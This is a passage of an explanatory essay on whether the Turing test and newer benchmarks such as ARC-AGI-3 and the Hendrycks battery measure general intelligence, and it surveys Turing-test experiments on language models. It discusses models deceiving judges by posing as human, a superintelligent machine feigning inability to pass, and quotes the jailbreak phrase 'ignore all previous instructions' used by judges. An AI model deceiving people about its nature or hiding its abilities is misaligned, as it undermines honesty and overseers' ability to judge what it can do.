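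French argued that a judge could use questions about unconscious associations to expose any machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do. For example, she could ask the witness to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people prefer it for the bear, though few could explain why. The judge would put many such questions to a large group of people beforehand and compare their ratings with the witness's. People vary, so one odd rating would prove nothing, but dozens might show that the witness was a machine.

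This prediction has not held up well. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a program could produce plausible ratings by counting how often words appeared near each other on web pages. Language models learn far richer associations from text. French himself wrote in *Science* in 2012 that huge collections of data might allow a machine to answer such questions. Language models may still miss associations that people seldom write down, but a program can evidently learn others without living a human life.

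His point about human likeness is much stronger. Hofstadter mentions that Dennett compared the judge's probes to questions that American soldiers used to catch German spies, such as who Mickey Mouse's girlfriend was. An intelligent German could easily fail, because the question tests where someone grew up. Hofstadter also liked the idea of watching a witness type one key at a time, since pauses and corrections reveal much about how a person thinks. A machine could produce excellent sentences and still pause where a person wouldn't.

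### Hayes and Ford on deception

In their 1995 paper "Turing Test Considered Harmful", the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that imitating people was the wrong goal for AI, and that the test encouraged researchers to build machines that were good at deception.

In Turing's own example, a machine that can add two five-digit numbers instantly has to wait half a minute, and perhaps get the sum wrong, to pass as human. It also has to invent a childhood, a job and a body. Lying like this takes some ability, because the machine has to keep its story consistent and anticipate what the judge will find plausible. But an engineer might help the machine pass by improving its lies, and would gain nothing in the test by improving its arithmetic.

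Hayes and Ford also criticised the test's experimental design. A machine passes when judges find no difference between it and a person, but careless judges will find no difference between almost any two things. Experimenters can reduce this problem by including a crude program that competent judges ought to catch. If the judges catch it but not the new machine, carelessness is less likely to explain why the machine passed.

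Their fear that the test would misdirect research has proved less accurate. Engineers mostly trained language models to predict text and be useful, and the models learned to imitate people in the process. But the argument still seems a good reason not to make imitation the goal.

### An expert judge with plenty of time

Suppose the judge is an expert and the conversation lasts a week. She can teach both witnesses a new game and see how they play, or return on Friday to something they claimed on Monday. Simple tricks would almost certainly fail, and Block's table would run out of replies within the first minute. If the machine still passed, the best explanation would be that it could learn, reason and remember about as well as an ordinary person, at least through text. Moor's case for treating a pass as evidence is strongest for a test like this. Block would still be right that passing does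 not define intelligence, and Searle could still deny that the machine understood anything.

The extra time makes the objections of French, Hayes and Ford more serious. A judge who has a week has more chances to find differences that have nothing to do with intelligence, and the machine has to conceal more of them. If the machine fails, we learn only that the judge found some difference between it and a person.

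The requirement to pass for human is a particular problem for recognising superintelligence. If the judge asked for a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century, and one witness supplied it in ten seconds, she would know which was the machine. To pass, a superintelligent machine would have to pretend it couldn't find the proof. A judge who wanted to know how capable the machine was would do better to keep the open questioning and drop the requirement.

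## Have machines passed the Turing test?

For most of the test's history, no program came close to passing it. ELIZA and Parry were convincing only in narrow roles, as a psychotherapist and a paranoid patient. In 1991 Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, which paid a few thousand dollars to the program that best imitated a person. In the early years, each conversational partner chose a single topic and the judge had to keep to it. The organisers later added larger prizes, including $25,000 for any program that convinced half the judges it was human, but no program had passed by the last contest in 2019.

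In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to The Daily Dot, it fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers counted this as a pass because Turing had predicted that machines would one day fool 30%, though he never made this the pass mark. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, note that this may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation.

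Language models do much better. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, San Diego tried GPT-4 in a two-party test, in which each judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. Judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people as human 67% of the time, so they could still tell the difference to some extent. A judge inclined to answer "human" raises the machine's score in a two-party test, but that inclination helps neither witness in a three-party test, where the judge has to choose between a machine and a person.

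### The San Diego experiments

Two of the San Diego researchers, Jones and Bergen (2026), then ran the three-party version, recruiting 126 of the university's students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released their first results in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026.

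Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, which gave the judge about four chances to question each witness.

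The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, an explanation of the game, and a summary of recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

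| Machine | Students | Online participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### Why the judges had to catch ELIZA

A machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person, which would give it a win rate of about 50%. Experimenters therefore look for evidence that the win rate is below 50%, and count the machine as passing if they find none.

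Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to deal with this problem, which Hayes and Ford had raised in 1995. ELIZA won only 31 of its 133 games, but would have won about half if the judges had been guessing. So the judges were paying attention and could tell some machines from people. But ELIZA is easy to catch, and judges who catch it may still miss a smaller difference. Too few games can also hide a real difference. Students picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, which was not significantly below chance. A machine with a true win rate of 40% would pass a test of that size about a third of the time.

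GPT-4.5's result is stronger because it doesn't depend on a null result. Judges picked it as the human in 185 of 254 games, well above chance in both groups. They evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

In one sense, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. A judge who always picked the witness that seemed *less* human as the person would have been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so if two people competed, one might win most of the time. On their view, a witness wins by matching the judge's idea of a person, and a machine can match it better than many people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

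### How much credit belongs to the prompt?

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so part of the success was arguably theirs. They reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems a fair answer to the charge of cheating. But GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the persona, which gave it no new ability to reason. A win rate that can double while the model's intelligence stays the same is a poor measure of intelligence.

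In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the research, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. A more recent experiment suggests that newer models can work this out. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) told ChatGPT 5.2 about their planned test and asked it to suggest a prompt. It wrote instructions for playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who answers briefly, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly approval. They used this prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer.

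The researchers ran the test in Finnish and predicted that the model would fail. Models have seen much less Finnish than English, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Each question went to both a person and the model, and the judge saw the two answers together. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model, and 3 were undecided.

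This is weaker evidence than the San Diego results. The sample was small, and there was no crude program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could recognize a machine at all. But the judges' reasons suggest that they weren't just guessing. In 23 rounds of questioning, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the answer. They were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier studies, where one group of people tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable clue. Here it misled the judges because they didn't expect a machine to write colloquial Finnish.

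### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed, though GPT-5's result was only just significantly above chance. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, since LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27% of their five-minute games with online participants. But these were different groups of people, and chance could explain a fall the size of LLaMa's. Within the 15-minute study, judges were no more accurate in games with more messages.

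### Which questions worked

Small talk filled most of the five-minute games. Judges also asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in half of the games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own examples include arithmetic, chess and poetry.

Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as typing random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions (e.g. "ignore all previous instructions"). They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer questions about being in love, for instance, because people have written so much about it. Few judges used strange messages or jailbreaks, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so the figures don't prove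 that these methods would help everyone.

Judges most often cited a witness's writing style as a reason for their verdict, but they were more accurate when they relied on how directly the witness answered or on what it did not know. One judge decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. A model can therefore lose the game by answering every question correctly.

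The students were better judges than the online participants with almost every kind of question. They had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Yet they picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges consistently more accurate.

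### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier experimenters had, and they got a very different result. Turing measured the machine against his party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, so they ran both the party game and the machine game 37 times each, with no time limit. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine game because Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

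Judges correctly identified the man in 43% of the party games, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. They correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%), so it clearly failed. Because judges did about as well in the party game as they would have by guessing, Temtsin and colleagues concluded that experimenters could skip that game and use 50% as the standard. Jones and Bergen used the same standard, so the scoring does not explain why their results were so different.

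The main differences between the tests are these:

| Test | Machine | Prompt | Time | Judges who picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student who writes formally | Unlimited, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Jones and Bergen, first study | GPT-4.5 | Young person who uses slang | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer study | GPT-5 | Young person who uses slang | 15 minutes | 41% |
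| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Young Finn, written by the model | Unlimited, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

The five-minute limit in earlier studies probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, although Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of it to that limit. Their games lasted 14 minutes on average, almost the same as in the longer San Diego study, where GPT-5 passed. They also found no significant relationship between a game's length and the judge's accuracy.

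The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, limit itself to two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and seldom end with a question. It would be odd for a student to chat in formal prose full of deliberate errors. They also told the model to wait before answering, but a language model cannot do this just by writing text. If their software added no delay, the model's speed may have revealed that it was a machine.

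GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than those that passed. In San Diego, judges correctly identified GPT-4o, a similar model, as the machine in 79% of games when it had no persona, and Jones and Bergen cite another three-party test in which judges identified an older model more than 90% of the time. Nobody in these experiments gave an older model a slangy persona in a three-party game, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. In two-party games with such a persona, however, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. This suggests a better prompt would have helped GPT-4-Turbo considerably, though perhaps not enough to pass.

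The judges and human witnesses may also have mattered. The Canterbury participants came to a laboratory, practised on a dummy chatbot and could take as long as they liked. Perhaps they tried harder than people playing online for money, and a human witness who tries harder is harder for a machine to beat. But in San Diego the students were only somewhat better judges than the online participants, so better judges probably could not account for most of the gap between 97% and 27%.

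The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-4-Turbo failed with one prompt, and some newer models have passed with other prompts before judges who had no special training. To find out what made the difference, researchers could rerun the Canterbury test with old and new models, giving each both kinds of prompt.

### Chatbots as judges

People are easily misled about whether they are talking to a machine. *When machines judge humanness* reports a 2026 study that tested whether machines are better judges. In each test, one of seven language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asked a hidden participant up to ten questions and then decided whether it was human. The participants were 20 volunteers and other language models. The judges asked 1,714 questions in 238 tests.

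The judges caught the machine in only 3 of 98 tests. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report on the study, all three were among the 49 tests in which the hidden model had only minimal instructions to act human. The judges never caught it in the other 49, where it had detailed instructions to adopt a personality, keep its answers short and make occasional typing errors.

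The judges correctly identified people as human in 123 of 140 tests (88%), but they also called 97% of the machines human. If half the participants had been machines, the judges would have been right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The study used models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But other researchers have found similar results. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part in the conversations. All of them were less accurate than the original judges, and overall they did worse than chance. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, nine AI models judged correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. Turing excluded voices from his test, so people's success with speech does not count against the results from written conversations.

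### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, have a $20,000 bet on a much longer test. In 2002 Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on a site run by the Long Now Foundation. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the record of the wager, the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

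The two men needed detailed rules because Turing had left so much unspecified. Kurzweil (2002) published them that April in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.

Each judge then says whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two of the judges say it is human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people. The ranking condition is demanding because even a perfect imitation of a person would have only about an even chance of finishing in the top half of the four, or slightly better since ties count in its favour.

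The San Diego results do not settle the bet, which appears to be still open. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a prediction-market page, says that the Long Now Foundation will arrange its own test and that no other test counts. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil did not try to claim victory on easier terms when Reading announced Goostman's pass. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he thought Goostman's conversation was poor and expected a long period of dubious claims.

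The two tests also differ in practical ways. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 176 messages instead of 22, and the judge could concentrate on one witness at a time. A persona that holds up in the short game may therefore fail in the interview. Still, a machine that beats people in 15-minute games has a far better chance of winning the bet than any program that existed in 2002.

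### Expert judges and hours of questioning

Nobody seems to have published a test that combines expert judges with hours of questioning. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as judges. They also suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, which their own judges never received.

The Finnish games come closest in length, but each participant was answering another judge's questions while asking their own, and the judges averaged only about five questions each. After five answers, a witness has said very little that it could contradict, which may be why the judges learned so little from looking for inconsistencies. They relied on earlier parts of the conversation in only 9 of 178 rounds, with no apparent benefit. A judge with two hours could collect dozens of claims about the witness's life and return to them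 later.

Expertise could help in two ways. Experts on language models would know more of the unusual methods that worked in San Diego and probably use them from the start. Experts on a subject could ask about things that outsiders seldom write about. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model reproduced the facts and slang of climbing but could not convincingly discuss fear or the discipline of training.

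If the experts caught the machine because it forgot what it had said an hour earlier, or could not learn from its mistakes, they would have found a real limit on its abilities. They would learn very little about how well it could think if they caught it with a jailbreak, or because it had never been afraid on a rock face.

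## Are there better tests of general intelligence?

An examiner can measure how capable a machine is by setting it tasks and scoring the results, without asking it to pass for human. But she has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, which depends on what she thinks intelligence is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter would average a machine's success across all possible environments. The AI researcher François Chollet would measure how efficiently it learns. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a set of tests modelled on those that psychologists give to people. In Marr's terms, each proposal is a theory of the top level, of what an intelligent system has to achieve. None is a full theory of intelligence, because none describes the processes that produce intelligent behaviour.

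### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence in words as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, the person or program that the examiner is testing.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a maze or a game of chess.
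- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits and a harder one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/4 and 1/32. The rewards below are made up.

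| Agent | Reward in simple environment | Reward in harder environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156 |

Agent A comes out ahead, although B does perfectly in the harder environment and A is nearly helpless there.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection has some merit, because a program that simulated a hospital might be millions of bits long, and success in that environment would then receive almost no weight, even if it mattered greatly to patients.

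Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments to test and no general method for finding the complexity of each one. To show that a program is the shortest that simulates an environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program and check that none of them simulates it. Some of those programs run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will run forever. The researcher can therefore keep finding shorter programs but can't in general know that she has found the shortest.

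Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype that tests agents on a random sample of environments. But an examiner still has to choose a programming language for measuring program length, and a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this choice can change agents' scores drastically, and they called the measure entirely subjective. Legg and Hutter's formula is a poor practical test, though it is a good definition for thinking about machines very unlike us.

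### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet, who was then at Google, thought that a high score for skill could be misleading. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in what they know about it or by supplying enough practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his definition works roughly like this:

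efficiency = (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising means how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 9,900. Knowledge and experience total 200 units for the first program and 10,000 for the second, so the first is 50 times as efficient, although an opponent could not tell them apart.

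*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. A surgeon who took twice as long to train as her colleague may now be just as good. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise concerns how well a machine performs, regardless of how much training it needed. Efficient learning matters most when a machine faces a task nobody has prepared it for.

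Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test this. In its puzzles, as in those of its easier variant ConceptARC, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the input is a three-by-three grid with some squares coloured, and the output is a nine-by-nine grid made of nine blocks. Each block that matches a coloured square in the input contains a copy of the whole input, and the other blocks are blank. If the input is a plus sign made of five squares, the output is five plus signs arranged in a larger plus sign.

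To solve it, a person needs some idea of objects, shapes and counting but no facts about the world. Chollet hoped this would put all solvers on roughly the same footing, so that differences in their scores would reflect how well they handled something new.

### How the ARC tests fell

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs contests and tests commercial models on his puzzles. In 2025 it introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Its report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that people with no training could solve every task, though no one person necessarily solved them all. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in May 2025. That year's contest attracted 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificially generated examples to reach that score, a great deal of experience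 by Chollet's standard.

A year later, models were scoring close to the maximum on the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a machine's score on each level is the human number of actions divided by its own, squared, with no bonus for beating the human. If a person needs 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

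The best model at the release scored 0.37%, and the best score in ARC Prize's revised figures the next month was 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The provider's harness also uses the company's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing a long history.

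The table shows how much this matters. Its standard scores for the last three models come from a news report, Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
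| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. Much of its trouble on the standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of what it had worked out.

The provider's harness seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. But developers could still put their own knowledge of a game into the software around the model. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general tools that are available to every user, but not software made for the benchmark.

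### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was more efficient on the games than the typical successful human player by ARC Prize's own measure, using fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and said it had been wrong.

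But the definition covers "any skill", and the games test very few. Their rules never change, their outcomes involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When it launched the test, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

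Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution, because the score counts a model's experience within a game but not its experience before the game began. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model may need few moves in the next one, and the benchmark will record this as efficient learning.

There is some evidence that this has happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought one would expect this from training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what data Anthropic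 used. They also aren't evidence about Astra, another company's model.

Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says one could count time, computation or data, and calls its decision to count actions "opinionated". Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. These figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI's price also covers hardware and profit, but people almost certainly use less energy than Astra.

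*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude for one type of puzzle. The results of 2026 make this warning more persuasive, because a machine that could acquire any skill as well as people do would not have shortcomings left for a new test to reveal.

### A battery of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a broader test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count a machine as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They choose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests vary together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels, with general intelligence at the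 top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities that a machine without a body could have: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They left out others in the theory, such as touch, smell and movement. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and they define AGI as a score of 100%.

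GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. The test thus identified a specific weakness that a five-minute conversation would probably miss. Newer models would presumably score higher overall.

The total is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the same weight, but other reasonable weights could give a different total. A model that scored zero for storing memories and perfectly on everything else would get 90%, even though it couldn't learn a job over several months. But people can be intelligent without being able to store new memories. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories, but he still scored above average on IQ tests.

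The battery also has the same gap as the tests it draws on. A psychologist can usually assume that a person who solves problems on request also sets and pursues goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that definitions of this kind leave open whether a machine must also set and pursue goals, or whether answering questions is enough.

### Does one factor explain a model's scores?

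In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general factor, which he called g, contributed to performance in every subject. On a varied set of tests, a single factor typically accounts for a little under half of the differences between people's scores.

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models. David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023). They thought three factors explained the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

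A common factor in models may not mean what it does in people. Some models have had much more training than others, and training on a wide range of text improves many skills at once. Scores on different tests would therefore rise together even if the skills depended on separate parts of the network. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

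Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it works only on differences between models. If every model scores zero for storing long-term memories, those scores can't correlate with scores on any other test. The studies give us some reason to expect that a model which beats another on several tests will beat it on another test of the same kind, but they don't show that a model which excels at mathematics can do everything a human mathematician can.

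### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, all at the University of California, San Diego, answer yes. They begin with GPT-4.5's success at Turing's game. (One of the four, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the GPT-4.5 experiments.) They assume that people have general intelligence, to different degrees. On this view, it would be unfair to require a machine to excel at everything, since nobody does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent.

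They are also impatient with critics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next task. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of excerpts from the comment, quotes them calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". ARC Prize writes a harder test whenever machines master the last one, but it differs from these critics because each test came with a definite prediction that could fail, and ARC Prize admitted it when one did.

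One reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. People often use the second term for a particular technological milestone, and a machine could have a good deal of general intelligence without reaching it. The post's larger objection is that Chen and colleagues were asking the wrong question.

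Another objection is that the comment treats people and language models as black boxes and compares only their outputs. People formed the concept of intelligence by observing other people, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers know they built language models to predict text. The objection has some merit, because a right answer can come from a shortcut, as the ConceptARC experiments showed. But engineers mostly do not know what algorithm the training produced, so we can't dismiss a model's abilities just because we know what they trained it to do.

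The evidence has also changed since Chen and colleagues wrote in February, and by September it was much harder to argue that the models were competent only at things resembling their training data. Results on ARC-AGI-3 had seemed to confirm that argument in March, when every model scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve. If general intelligence means competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, the best models now have a considerable amount of it. They still fall short of Hendrycks's and ARC Prize's stricter standards, so much of the dispute is about where to put the threshold.

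### Comparing the tests

The Turing test is broader in principle than most of its replacements because the judge can ask about anything, but in practice most judges made small talk.

| Test | Breadth | Resistance to preparation | Dependence on human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Anything the judge can type | Judges can improvise, but a persona helps greatly | Very high |
| Universal intelligence | Every environment a computer could simulate | Very high in theory | Very low |
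| ARC-AGI-3 | Small games with fixed rules | The games are hidden, but similar ones are easy to make | Moderate, since people must be able to solve the games |
| Hendrycks battery | Ten mental abilities | Low if developers can predict the questions | Moderate, since the list comes from human psychology |

According to the ARC Prize report for 2025, a model can have an advantage even on hidden puzzles if it has learned enough about the test's format, which the report describes as a new form of contamination. Google's Gemini 3 received an ARC puzzle as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, and its reasoning still referred to the correct colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. A judge in a Turing test can at least respond to such knowledge by changing the subject.

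The tests that researchers can run also have a ceiling at about the human level. A machine gets full marks on ARC-AGI-3 for matching the number of actions humans take, and on the Hendrycks battery for matching a well-educated adult. A perfect score on either would not show whether the machine was slightly better than people or far beyond them. Legg and Hutter's measure has no such ceiling, but nobody can compute it.

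A test for superintelligence could instead use problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions people can check, such as open questions in mathematics. A machine that solved many of them would show that it could outdo the best human experts, whether or not it thought as they do. Testing it on politics or moral philosophy would be much harder, because people cannot agree on which answers are right.

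## Can superintelligence be forecast without a theory of intelligence?

An examiner can test only machines that already exist. To predict what later machines will do, forecasters usually extend a rising trend, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, the length of task a machine can finish, or a combined score on many tests. Others ask experts for a date. None of these methods needs a full theory of intelligence, but each assumes something about what intelligence is.

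### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

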